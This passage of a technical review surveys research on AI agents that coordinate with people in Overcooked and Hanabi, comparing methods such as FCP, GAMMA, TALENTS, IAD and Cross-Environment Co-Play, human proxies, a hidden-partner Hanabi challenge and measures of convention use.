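The clearest disagreement is about FCP. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, it beat the clone-trained agent with people. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the clone-trained agent beat FCP by 27 points in one kitchen and 51 in the other. Both can't be right about the methods in general, but the two groups didn't test quite the same things:

| | Strouse and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
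|---|---|---|
| Recordings for human data | 5 per kitchen, half of them for the clone | 15 long or 38 short |
| Self-play agents in the FCP population | 32 | 8 |
| Training of the FCP agent | 1 billion timesteps | 100 million timesteps |
| Kitchens in the human study | the five standard ones | Counter Circuit and a harder new one |

All these differences favour the method that won. The smaller population probably explains only part of the reversal, since deliveries with the proxy fell by just 14% when Strouse and colleagues went from 32 self-play agents to 8. The shorter training may matter more. Rankings also change between research groups when no human data is involved. GAMMA scored higher than MEP with people in Liang and colleagues' study, but in Kang and colleagues' study, games with GAMMA had a third fewer deliveries than games with MEP. Researchers usually tune their own method more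 carefully than its rivals, so a single study's ranking isn't strong evidence.

The newest results don't settle whether simulated partners are enough without human data. GOAT beat a clone-trained agent, which is evidence that they can be enough in those two kitchens. State blocking and the 2026 method that trains across many kitchens beat other methods that use no human data, but neither was compared with an agent that used some. Nobody has compared these three with the human-steered version of GAMMA.

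"Without human data" can also be slightly generous. The FCP agent never trained with human data, but Strouse and colleagues had some when they chose agents for the human study, because they guided that choice with tests on held-out partners, one of them a human proxy.

Whether simulated partners are more useful than a clone of human players seems to depend on how much the rules of the game determine good play. In Counter Circuit, an agent that copes with any competent cook will do fairly well, and training with MEP's simulated partners led to a higher score (76 points) than training with a clone (54). In Multi-strategy Counter, the cooks also have to settle on a recipe, and training with the clone did better (85 points, against 64 for MEP). Hanabi depends even more on conventions. In two-player tests by Dizdarević and colleagues, off-belief learning did better with human proxies than a best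 response to a clone trained on 1,000 games, but worse than a best response to a clone trained on the full 101,000.

The Hanabi result also shows why the amount of data matters. With only a few recordings, the clone is poor, and a good method that uses no human data can beat an agent that relies on the recordings. With plenty of recordings, the clone learns customs that no simulation would produce. For amounts in between, the best use of recordings is probably GAMMA's, which is to decide which simulated partners the agent should practice with most. The only evidence for this so far is one study in two kitchens, and in one of them the benefit could be due to chance.

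Scores may also understate what human data contributes. In the FCP study, the clone-trained agent and the population-play agent delivered about the same number of soups, but people preferred the clone-trained one (p = 0.003). People also rated Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' clone-trained agents highly, which fits the same pattern.

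## Adapting to new partners and new settings

An agent that meets a new person isn't told their style of play, so it has to infer from the first few seconds which of its training partners the person resembles. The kitchen layout may also be new, and agents often fail in a new kitchen even with a familiar partner.

### Inferring the partner's type

Suppose an agent has trained with two types of cook: fetchers, who mostly carry onions, and servers, who mostly carry dishes and soup. When a game with a new partner starts, the agent gives each type a probability of 0.5. The partner is standing empty-handed between the onions and the dishes. In that position, fetchers step towards the onions 60% of the time and servers 20% of the time.

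By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each type is proportional to its old probability times the probability that this type would have acted as the partner did. If the partner steps towards the onions, then

P(fetcher) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

If the same percentages apply to the next steps, a second step towards the onions raises the probability to 0.90, and a third raises it to 0.96. An action is informative only if one type takes it more often than the other. If both types always put an onion in the pot when they are holding one, the agent learns nothing from seeing it.

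The agent then has to decide when to act on its belief. Suppose a policy specialized for fetchers scores 200 with a fetcher and 40 with a server, while a cautious policy scores 140 with either. At the start, the specialized policy has an expected score of 120, so the cautious one is better. After one step towards the onions, the specialized policy's expected score rises to 160, and the agent should switch to it.

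An agent with memory could learn all this just by training with many partners. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) finds that such agents learn to model their partners, but only in tasks where the best action depends on who the partner is. Even in those tasks, training can get stuck on a policy like the cautious one, because that policy is easier to learn.

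*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. One player sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends a letter from A to D. The other either guesses the number, gaining a point if right and losing one if wrong, or passes for no points. The guesser then finds out the number. Each simulated sender has a private code. A guesser who doesn't know the code and can't learn it does best by always passing, which scores zero. One who passes only when a letter first appears, and then remembers what it meant, scores about 12 points on average. As the researchers added more senders to the training pool, an ordinary best response failed to adapt to the variety of codes and settled on a fixed policy.

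Their remedy is to train several specialists and choose between them during play. They first measure how similar the training partners are by how well they work together. If two self-play pairs score 200 and 160, and average 90 when they swap partners, their similarity is (90 + 90) / (200 + 160), or 0.5. They then group similar pairs and train one specialist as a best response to each group. They also train networks to predict a partner's next job, such as fetching a plate, with one network for each group and one for all the groups together. During play, the agent uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions best match those of the general network.

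In Overcooked, this agent matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens, and in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, Ni and colleagues also varied the number of training partners from 5 to 75. Adding partners helped both methods, but it helped the specialists more. A larger partner population therefore seems to help more when the agent can tell the partners apart.

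All of these test partners were simulated, and each kept the same policy throughout the game. Their fixed policies probably explain why the agent did best when it based its choice on the whole game so far instead of the last few steps. If a human partner changed plans halfway through, evidence from before the change could mislead the agent.

### How TALENTS handles partners who change

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, designed their agent, TALENTS, for partners who may change strategy. They train it in three steps:

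1. Record games between simulated players from several populations. Train a variational autoencoder, similar to GAMMA's, to compress a player's recent behaviour into a code and predict the player's next actions from it.
2. Sort the codes into clusters, each of which stands for one strategy. The program chooses the number of clusters that separates the codes most cleanly.
3. Use the decoder to generate partners from each cluster, and train the agent with them by reinforcement learning. The agent receives the partner's cluster as an input, which makes some of its actions more likely and others less likely.

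During play, the agent keeps a weight w for each of the K clusters. When the partner takes action a, it updates the weight of each cluster c in two steps:

w̃_c ∝ w_c · p(a | c)^η

w_c = (1 − α) · w̃_c + α/K

With η = 1, the first line is Bayes' rule. The second line takes a small share α of the total weight and divides it equally among the clusters, so no cluster's weight gets close to zero. The agent then acts as if the partner belonged to the cluster with the highest weight.

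The second line makes a big difference when a partner changes strategy. Suppose the cook from the earlier example steps towards the onions 50 times, then starts stepping towards the dishes, which servers do 60% of the time and fetchers 20%. With Bayes' rule alone, the agent must see 50 steps towards the dishes before it considers the two types equally likely again. With α = 0.05, the probability of "fetcher" never rises above about 0.96, and three steps towards the dishes bring it below 0.5.

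Li and colleagues tested this by changing the partner halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without the second line kept its first conclusion and scored much lower in the second half.

The experiments used a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, orders that expire and food that can burn. The table shows average scores with 12 simulated partners kept out of training. These scores aren't comparable with those from ordinary Overcooked.

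| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Best response to a population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 461 | 418 | 387 |
| Hallway | 688 | 377 | 232 |
| Ring | 547 | 454 | 90 |
| Forced Coordination | 28 | 41 | 70 |

TALENTS performed best in three kitchens but worst in Forced Coordination. Li and colleagues suggest that success there requires each cook to stick to a fixed role, so an agent built to adapt to many kinds of partners, including uncooperative ones, may do worse.

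The researchers then collected data from 119 people, who each played one four-minute round with each of the three agents. Each person played in one of three kitchens: Open, Hallway or Forced Coordination. TALENTS scored significantly higher than the other two agents, and people rated it higher than the ordinary best response for trust and for how smoothly they worked together. The main results combine the three kitchens, so they don't show whether TALENTS was also weak with people in Forced Coordination.

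The analysis also seems to cover fewer than 119 people, because the researchers excluded those who were inactive or failed an attention check. The published statistics imply about 86 people for scores (F(2,166)) and about 64 for ratings (F(2,122)). None of the three agents trained with human data, so TALENTS has to match each person to a strategy it learned from simulated players.

### How IAD learns separate skills

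An agent can also adapt without identifying its partner's type. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) divides the agent into two levels. The upper level has a memory of the game so far and picks one of five or six numbered skills. The lower level chooses movements based on that skill. A third output determines when the current skill ends and the upper level picks again.

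The skills have no meaning when training starts, and with only the ordinary reward they often all turn into the same behaviour. The method, IAD (short for intrinsic action disentanglement), prevents this with a bonus for the lower level:

bonus = KL(π(· | s, z) ‖ π̄(· | s))

The first policy is what the agent does in situation s with skill z, and π̄ is the average over all skills, weighted by how often the upper level would pick them. With two equally likely skills, the bonus is 0.69 if one always moves the agent left and the other always moves it right, and zero if both make it act the same way. The weight of the bonus falls from 1 to 0.05 during training, so the score matters more towards the end.

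The formula only makes the skills different from one another and contains nothing about the partner, although Ahmad and colleagues describe the skills as responses to particular kinds of partner. Any link to the partner has to come from the upper level, which gets more reward when it picks a skill that suits the partner. To teach it this, IAD trains with 16 self-play partners of varying style and ability.

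The researchers compared IAD with FCP and with HiPT, an earlier two-level method without this bonus. The table shows average scores with a clone of human players and with 24 people, who each played with both HiPT and IAD.

| Kitchen | FCP, clone | HiPT, clone | IAD, clone | HiPT, people | IAD, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 119 | 93 | 149 | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 80 | 66 | 124 | 136 | 198 |
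| Coordination Ring | 79 | 78 | 97 | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 38 | 35 | 44 | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 31 | 25 | 35 | 20 | 35 |

The paper's text reports that IAD outscored HiPT by 22% to 47% when partnered with people, but the averages in its table imply gains of 30% to 75%. IAD is ahead in every kitchen either way. The table doesn't show how much scores varied, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers left FCP out of the human study to keep the sessions short, although it had outscored HiPT in all five kitchens when the partner was the clone.

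### Why agents fail in a new kitchen

The agents above were tested in the same kitchens they trained in. An agent that has trained in only one kitchen usually can't cook in another. When Jha and colleagues placed FCP and E3T agents in 100 new kitchens, the agents delivered no soups.

In a fixed kitchen, a rule such as "go to the third square from the left and interact" earns the same reward as "take the onion to the pot". Training therefore doesn't favor the more general rule, and the specific one stops working once the pot moves. Training with more partners in the same kitchen doesn't solve this problem, because the pot stays in the same place.

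Jha and colleagues' method, Cross-Environment Cooperation, gives an agent a different kitchen in each game and a copy of itself as the partner. If J(π, π; m) is the average return in kitchen m, the agent maximizes

J(π) = average of J(π, π; m) over all kitchens m

A program generates the kitchens by taking the walls of one of the five standard kitchens and removing everything else. It then puts at least one pot, onion pile, plate pile and serving area where a cook can reach them, adds some extras, and sometimes rotates the kitchen. This can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. The program rejects any that match the standard five, which the researchers kept for testing.

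The first test of the idea used a very simple game in which two players score by standing on opposite green squares. Agents that had trained with the squares in random places scored 0.93 with new partners in an arrangement they had never seen, where a perfect player would score about 0.96. Ordinary self-play agents had trained on that arrangement but did badly with new partners, because some had learned to go up and others to go down.

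Training across different kitchens helps agents work with new partners, partly because it breaks up fixed routines. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, ordinary self-play agents followed one route and seemed to use only one of the two pots. A partner who walked the other way could push them into squares where they had little experience. The agents trained across kitchens moved around more evenly and spent most of their time near the pots, the ingredients and the serving area. This fits Gessler and colleagues' finding that many failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations.

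In the study with 80 people, these agents also had the fewest collisions. Jha and colleagues think this helps explain why people rated the agents above E3T even though the agents scored lower. An agent that gets out of the way is pleasant to work with, but it may lose points by going along with a person's poor plan.

An extra 100 million timesteps of practice in one standard kitchen raised the agents' cross-play score there but lowered it in new kitchens. Agents without memory either failed to learn or adapted badly.

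### The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge

The test kitchens in that study were only partly new, because the agents had trained in kitchens with the same walls. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder test. Its training kitchens have randomly placed walls and objects, and the agents never see the walls of the standard kitchens during training. The tests use the five standard kitchens and 32 others, which are mostly mirrored, rotated or narrowed versions of simple ones.

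The researchers trained agents by self-play and compared four ways of choosing the training kitchens. The simplest generates them at random. PLR saves useful kitchens and reuses them, ACCEL makes small changes to existing ones, and PAIRED trains another network to design kitchens. The table shows average scores in self-play.

| Choice of training kitchens | Five standard kitchens | 32 other kitchens |
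|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| PLR | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| The five standard kitchens themselves | 216.8 | – |

Even the PAIRED agents delivered less than one soup per game on average. The last row shows that the same network can learn all five standard kitchens if it practises in them. The agents did worst in kitchens with narrow corridors or long distances between objects. Their scores also changed a lot when the researchers rotated or mirrored a kitchen, even though the best plan stayed the same.

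About a quarter of the random kitchens were impossible to complete, for example because a wall cut the cooks off from something they needed. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) avoids this problem by checking its 6,000 generated kitchens with a path-finding program. The amount of training may also matter. Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained each agent for about 400 million timesteps, while Jha and colleagues used 3 billion.

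In a preliminary test, Ruhdorfer and colleagues also retrained agents with Jha and colleagues' method. The agents averaged only 0.46 points in the 32 other kitchens, which suggests that the success of Cross-Environment Cooperation depends heavily on test kitchens having walls arranged like those in training.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

New partners and new kitchens cause different problems, so it makes sense to vary both in training. Jha and colleagues tried this by making the partner act at random half the time, as in E3T, but the average score in the five standard kitchens fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suspect the extra randomness requires a larger network and longer training.

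A different way of choosing partners worked better. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, also mix the agent's own policy with random actions, but the share of random actions differs from partner to partner. Some partners also favour particular actions, such as moving left. The program tries out many combinations of partner and kitchen, playing several games with each, and trains the agent on the combinations with the highest

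variance of the scores / (average score)²

Suppose half the games with one combination score 0 and half score 40. The variance is 400 and the average is 20, so the value is 1. If half score 180 and half score 220 instead, the variance is the same but the average is 200, so the value is only 0.01. The program therefore prioritizes combinations in which the agent sometimes succeeds and often fails.

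The researchers tested this in small kitchens of five by five squares, using simulated partners and three layouts that the agents had not trained on.

| Partners in training | Choice of kitchens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the agent | Random | 23.9 |
| Randomly varied | Random | 49.9 |
| Chosen with the kitchen | Chosen with the partner | 58.9 |

Most of the improvement came from varying the partners, and selecting them more carefully added another 9 points. In a separate study with 12 people, agents trained with the partner method scored higher than self-play, MEP and E3T agents. But those agents had trained in the same fixed kitchens where they played with people, so the study doesn't measure how well the combined method works with people.

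### Cross-Environment Co-Play

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* introduces Cross-Environment Co-Play, which combines Jha and colleagues' kitchens with an FCP-style partner population. Training has two stages:

1. Train several agents separately by self-play across generated kitchens. Freeze six of them, with versions saved early, midway and late in training, as the partner population P.
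2. Train a new agent with these partners, again across generated kitchens.

In the second stage, the agent maximizes

J(π) = average of J(π, h; m) over all partners h in P and all kitchens m

FCP averages only over partners, and Cross-Environment Cooperation only over kitchens.

The partners develop different conventions even though they all practised in many kitchens. For example, in one position in Coordination Ring, some set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. The new agent therefore encounters both conventions in training.

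It also learns to predict what the kitchen will look like one timestep later. A network with a memory summarizes the game so far in a list of numbers, z, called the *latent state*. One part of the agent uses z to choose an action a. Another uses z and a to predict the next situation, s′, with the loss

L = −log p(s′ | z, a)

Training maximizes J − λL, where λ sets the importance of the predictions. The agent already knows its own action, so it mainly has to predict what its partner will do. For instance, to predict that a pot will gain an onion, it has to predict that the partner will put one in. The summary z must therefore contain information about the partner as well as the kitchen. Removing the prediction task lowered cross-play scores.

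### Separating new partners from new places

The researchers used a simple foraging game to test adaptation to new partners and new settings separately. Two agents move around a grid with two goals, A and B, and score only when both stand on the same goal. The test partners and the goal positions can each be familiar or new.

All the methods did well when the partners and goal positions were familiar. Ordinary self-play and FCP failed when the goals were in new positions. Cross-Environment Cooperation handled new positions well, but its score dropped with new partners. Its agents had learned to reach a goal by practicing in many settings, but they had not learned to agree on one with an unfamiliar partner. When both the partners and the positions were new, it scored about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play.

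This seems to conflict with Jha and colleagues' result in their game with green squares, where practice in many places was almost enough. But when the game had four good plans instead of two, the score with new partners fell from 0.93 to 0.40. Changing the setting probably helps an agent avoid habits tied to a particular place, but several plans can still be equally good. The agent then has to watch what its partner does, and it can learn to do this only if its partners differ in training.

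### Results in Overcooked and with 73 people

Cross-Environment Co-Play had the highest average cross-play score across the five standard kitchens, even though it had seen none of them and most of the other agents had trained in each one. It also outscored Cross-Environment Cooperation in another 100 generated kitchens, where the agents trained in a single kitchen failed.

In the human study, 73 people each played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They played one 200-timestep game with each of six agents, including FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and Cross-Environment Cooperation. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than all of them in both kitchens. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating, and said it got in their way less.

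These results are good evidence that varied partners add something to varied kitchens, but there are three reasons for caution:

- **The walls were familiar.** The agents had practised between the walls of both test kitchens, with the objects in other places. The study doesn't show how the method would do in the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge.
- **E3T was missing.** It had scored higher with people than Cross-Environment Cooperation in the same two kitchens in Jha and colleagues' study, so it would have been an important rival.
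- **The method needs more training in total.** If each partner trains for 3 billion timesteps, like the final agent, the whole process takes 21 billion. Jha and colleagues' agents were still improving after 3 billion, so a single self-play agent trained for much longer might close some of the gap.

### What the latent state contains

To find out what the agent had learned about its partners, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from z whether a partner came from early, midway or late in training. Its predictions were better than chance and improved as the game went on. The same test on a Cross-Environment Cooperation agent didn't show this pattern.

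The agent also acts on this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, it is holding an onion, the upper pot needs one more onion, and the right-hand pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent usually uses the right-hand pot, which is closer, because the partner will probably bring another onion. With a weak partner, it prefers to fill the upper pot so that at least one soup starts cooking.

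For human partners, the classifier's estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported. The agent also predicted people's movements better than chance, and more accurately for those who scored higher. But the researchers conclude that z captures a partner's broad skill, not their specific intentions. Knowing that a cook is a beginner helps the agent decide how much to rely on them, but it doesn't reveal which pot they are about to use. A skilled person with unusual habits might also be classified as a beginner, because all the skilled partners in training came from self-play.

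Clones of people served only as test partners. Training with them across thousands of kitchens would be difficult because the standard recordings come from only five kitchens, and a clone may behave very differently from a person in any other. One possible solution is Yang and colleagues' optimal behaviour prior, which starts the clone from an agent that can already cook in many kitchens.

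## Testing with simulated people

Tests with people take time and money and cannot be repeated exactly, whereas a program can play thousands of games with an agent overnight. Most researchers therefore test their agents with a human proxy, a program trained on recordings of human play, before they recruit anyone. Some studies, such as the Overcooked tests of MIMIC, use only proxies. How well an agent's scores with a proxy predict its scores with people depends on the recordings and on how closely the proxy plays like a person.

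### Held-out clones

Later Overcooked studies follow Carroll and colleagues in cloning the proxy from recordings that aren't used to train the agent. The test can still be unfair if researchers try 50 versions of an agent and publish the one that scores highest with the proxy, because choosing it this way partly fits the agent to the proxy.

The proxy's share of the recordings can also be very small. The appendix of *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes a 70–30 split of the 2019 Overcooked recordings:

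| Kitchen | Recordings for the training clone | Recordings for the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 14 | 5 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 14 | 5 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 5 |
| Forced Coordination | 9 | 3 |
| Counter Circuit | 13 | 5 |

A recording lasts about 1,200 timesteps and shows two people, so five recordings contain about 12,000 decisions by at most ten people. The proxy for Forced Coordination learned from six people at most. If one person in ten has a habit that matters, such as always waiting for the other cook to move first, there is a 35% chance that none of ten people has it and a 53% chance that none of six does. Playing more games with the proxy makes the agent's average score more precise, but it doesn't add any people to the sample.

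Both groups of recordings also come from the same pool of online workers, and the two clones usually share a design. In Carroll and colleagues' study, for example, both clones took a random action when they got stuck, so an agent that learned to exploit this rule in training would also score higher when tested with the proxy.

Proxies can still rank agents correctly. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored highest both with the proxies and with the 73 people in its study. Ahmad and colleagues' agent, IAD, scored higher than HiPT in every kitchen, whether the partner was a clone or a person. But IAD's scores with the clone were poor predictors of its scores with people, which were much lower in Coordination Ring and much higher in Asymmetric Advantages. The games with people may have been longer or shorter, but that wouldn't explain why one score fell and the other rose.

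### A Hanabi challenge with hidden partners

Dizdarević and colleagues designed the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge so that entrants can't fit their agents to the test partners. These partners are four proxies for human Hanabi players, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. The organisers first trained the proxies to imitate play from about 148,000 human games, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. They keep the proxies and most of the games private. Entrants can use 3,079 public games (1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three), about 2% of the total.

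Entrants register their experiment and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games. Their agent plays over the internet with proxies on the organisers' server and receives only the information a player in its seat would have. The organisers then publish the agent's mean and median scores.

An optional second task tests how well the agent predicts people. The agent receives the history of a private human game up to some point and gives a probability for each possible next move. The organisers measure its cross-entropy loss over all the moves (lower is better).

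The table shows the first leaderboard, from June 2025. All scores are out of 25, and a team that loses all its lives scores zero.

| Agent | Two players, mean | Two players, median | Two players, prediction loss | Three players, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 11.55 |
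| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 12.87 |
| Self-play anchored to a clone | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | – | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | – | 14.38 |
| Plain clone | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.31 |

Off-belief learning, which uses no human data, came first in the two-player game, though the organisers had no three-player version to test. They conclude that existing methods can't make good use of a small set of human games. Fictitious Co-Play did much worse than it had in Overcooked, even with 144 training partners (four saved versions of each of 36 agents). This fits the idea that simulated partners can't cover all the private codes that Hanabi allows.

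The plain clone predicted people's moves best but was by far the worst teammate. It can predict well overall and still make mistakes in unusual positions, and three bad plays are enough to lose a game.

### Language models in Hanabi

Dizdarević and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in text before it answers, without training it specifically for Hanabi. Its median score in the two-player game was 0, so it lost all its lives in at least half of its games. It averaged 9.91 when its prompt included a description of the players' conventions, so its other games must have averaged about 20. It therefore seems to understand the game fairly well but makes too many fatal mistakes.

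In the three-player game, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score among the entrants, but it played only 100 games. If it scored zero in a quarter of them and about 20 in the rest, the standard error of its average is about 0.9 points. Its lead of 0.6 points over the anchored self-play agent could easily be chance.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players. The strongest results mostly came from prompts that listed the possible identities of each card and asked the model to calculate probabilities. Without such prompts, models that reason at length before they answer, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, averaged over 13, while models that don't averaged under 10.

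These scores aren't comparable with those on the leaderboard, because teams that lost all their lives kept their points and every teammate was a copy of the same model. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 in two-player games under these easier conditions. Each model played only ten games per team size, and all 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would play.

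When Ramesh and colleagues put different models in one team, the team scored higher than a team of copies of the weaker model and lower than a team of copies of the stronger one. Self-play agents usually do far worse than this with unfamiliar partners. Language models may coordinate better because they learn from much of the same human text, although Hayler and colleagues found that two models can still interpret the same signal in opposite ways.

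### One community's conventions

All the games used for the challenge come from hanab.live, and the players follow the H-Group conventions, which their community publishes and teaches. The conventions are a collection of techniques rather than a single strategy. Players learn more techniques as they improve, and they mix them within a game, so Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the data contains a variety of styles.

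A high score is still evidence mainly of how well an agent plays with this community. In Hu and colleagues' study, an agent trained on games from a different website did better than human experts when paired with beginners, but worse than them when paired with experts. An agent that does well in the challenge could instead do poorly with casual players, who may not know the conventions and who make mistakes that the recorded players don't. None of the public games scored below 13 points.

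Checks by Dizdarević and colleagues suggest that the proxies play much like the recorded people. In two-player games, the move a person chose was among a proxy's two most likely moves 82% of the time and among its four most likely 95% of the time. But the researchers say the final test has to be direct play with people, which they haven't done.

### The convention gap

A proxy's average can look right even if the proxy has missed some of the conventions people use. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) proposed a way to measure how much players get from hints beyond their literal meaning. For every card someone plays, the method calculates how likely the card was to fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player could see.

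Suppose the hints show that your card is red or blue and that its number is between 2 and 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. Outside the stacks, you can see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3. Your card could be any of the eight remaining copies: a red 2, 3, 4 or 5, a blue 2 or 5, or either of two blue 4s. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s fit on a stack, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8.

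The *convention gap* is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed:

gap = (1/N) Σ p̂ᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

N is the number of plays, p̂ᵢ is the literal failure probability of play i, and yᵢ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it didn't. If the average literal failure probability is 40% but only 20% of plays fail, the gap is +20 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

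- The shuffle is fair.
- The player uses only what happened in the game and the cards in view.
- The partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content.

If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a lasting gap means that the partner's choices carried extra information. A partner can produce a positive gap without an agreed convention, just by preferring to point at playable cards.

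| Who played the cards | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| People paired with people | +26.2 |
| People paired with programs | +16.4 |
| Rule-based programs paired with each other | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | +1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | +21.7 |

The figure for pairs of people comes from 425 games on hanab.live. The rule-based programs mostly played cards that were certain to fit, which gives a gap of zero whatever the partner does. Off-belief learning is a useful check because level 1 learns to interpret hints literally and each higher level infers more from them. The gap rose with each level.

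In games between people and programs, how often people's plays failed depended heavily on the program. Each game paired a person with one of three programs, chosen at random. The cards people played had about the same literal risk with all three, between 38% and 41%. With a program that gave informative hints, 34% of those plays failed. With the two programs that chose hints to prompt a particular action, the failure rate was as low as 14%. Two participants made over half of the human plays, but the difference also appeared when the researchers compared games by the same person.

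### Conventions that clones lose

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) breaks the gap down by situation. People and level-5 agents have almost the same gap, about +40, when a player receives a colour hint about a card and immediately plays that card. The biggest difference is when a player hints about one card to signal that their partner should play another, which the hanab.live community calls a *finesse*.

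In one kind of finesse, a player receives a colour hint about one card and immediately plays a different card that no hint has pointed to. Based only on the literal meaning of the hints, this play has a 70% chance of failing. It failed only 6% of the time when people made it, but level-5 agents rarely try it.

To test whether cloning preserves such conventions, Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the challenge's public two-player games. The clone lost all its lives in every game with a copy of itself, so they measured it in 500 games with a level-5 agent. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

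| Situation | People | Level-5 agents | Clone of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest card, played right after a colour hint about it | about +51 | +57 | +60 |
| Played right after a colour hint about another card | +61 | +14 | −6 |
| Played right after a number hint about another card | +41 | +10 | −8 |
| Newest card, with no hint about it | +49 | +24 | −32 |
| Older card, with no hint about it | +43 | +18 | −18 |

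The clone learned the common convention but did worse than chance in the rare situations. When it played its newest card without a hint about that card, the play failed 96% of the time. The human figures come from other games on the same site. In the public games, which the clone learned from, the human figures for the last four rows are lower (+35 to +49) but still far above the clone's.

Rarity probably explains much of this. Fewer than 2% of the plays in the public games follow a hint about another card, so the clone has roughly 800 examples to learn from. As a control, the researchers trained a clone of level-5 play in the same way on the same amount of data. It reproduced most of the level-5 agents' pattern of gaps, so cloning can copy conventions that appear often enough.

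However, the choice of test partner makes the clone's results harder to interpret. Playing an unhinted card is safe only if the partner meant the hint as a signal, and level-5 agents seldom send this signal. A real member of the community might also fail often with such a partner. Fukushima and Puphal point out that, with the same partner, the control clone reached +3 on newest cards with no hint about them. But that clone had learned its conventions from level-5 agents, so it shared them with its partner.

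Another experiment in the same paper shows that a partner can strongly affect the gap. When a level-5 agent played with a level-1 agent instead of a copy of itself, its gap on cards it played right after a colour hint fell from +40 to +14. Its failure rate on those cards rose from about 1% to 13%, although its policy hadn't changed. A cleaner test of the clone would give it positions from real human games and compare its choices with the players' choices.

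### What this means for the challenge's proxies

Fukushima and Puphal didn't measure the challenge's own proxies. Those proxies learned from about 60 times as many two-player games as this clone, so they may have seen more than 40,000 plays that followed a hint about another card. More data helped the control clones. The correlation between their pattern of gaps and the level-5 agents' rose from 0.84 with 1,858 games to 0.97 with 20,000. The proxies may therefore have kept the finesse, but the published checks aren't enough to tell, because a proxy could lose a convention that affects 2% of plays and still match people's overall accuracy and hint rate.

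If the proxies have lost the finesse, agents that also lack it, such as the off-belief agent in first place, probably score too high on the leaderboard, though the effect could be small. When Fukushima and Puphal blocked level-5 agents from making the kind of play that contributed most to their gap, the average score fell by only 0.4 points. Blocking an equal number of plays at random lowered it by 0.3. The agents partly made up for the loss by playing the same cards later. When the researchers blocked the eight largest kinds of play together, the score fell by 1.8 points. They couldn't test the finesse this way because the agents hardly use it.

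The public games also overstate how well the community plays. They average 23.4 points, while the recent games that Fukushima and Puphal took from the same site, without selecting by score, average 18.5. Real partners from hanab.live may therefore lose more games than the challenge's recordings suggest.

### Realism and usefulness

A test partner should behave as much like a person as possible, but the most realistic human model doesn't always train the best agent. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, studied this in two tasks. In one, a car drives on a motorway among simulated drivers. In the other, a robot reaches for an object that a simulated person is holding out.

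Eight models simulated drivers: three followed traffic rules with settings fitted to real data, three were neural networks trained on recordings, and two accelerated and steered at random. For the handover, six models simulated how a person's hand moves. Separate versions were fitted for training and testing. The driving models used 40 recordings of German motorways for training and 20 for testing, and the handover models used six pairs of people for training and six for testing.

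The researchers trained an agent with each model, repeating this with three random seeds, and tested every agent with the test versions of all the models. They then asked which agent they would have ended up with if they had picked the training model with the best realism score. The loss from that choice is the *regret*:

regret = (best average reward − reward of the chosen agent) / (best average reward − worst average reward)

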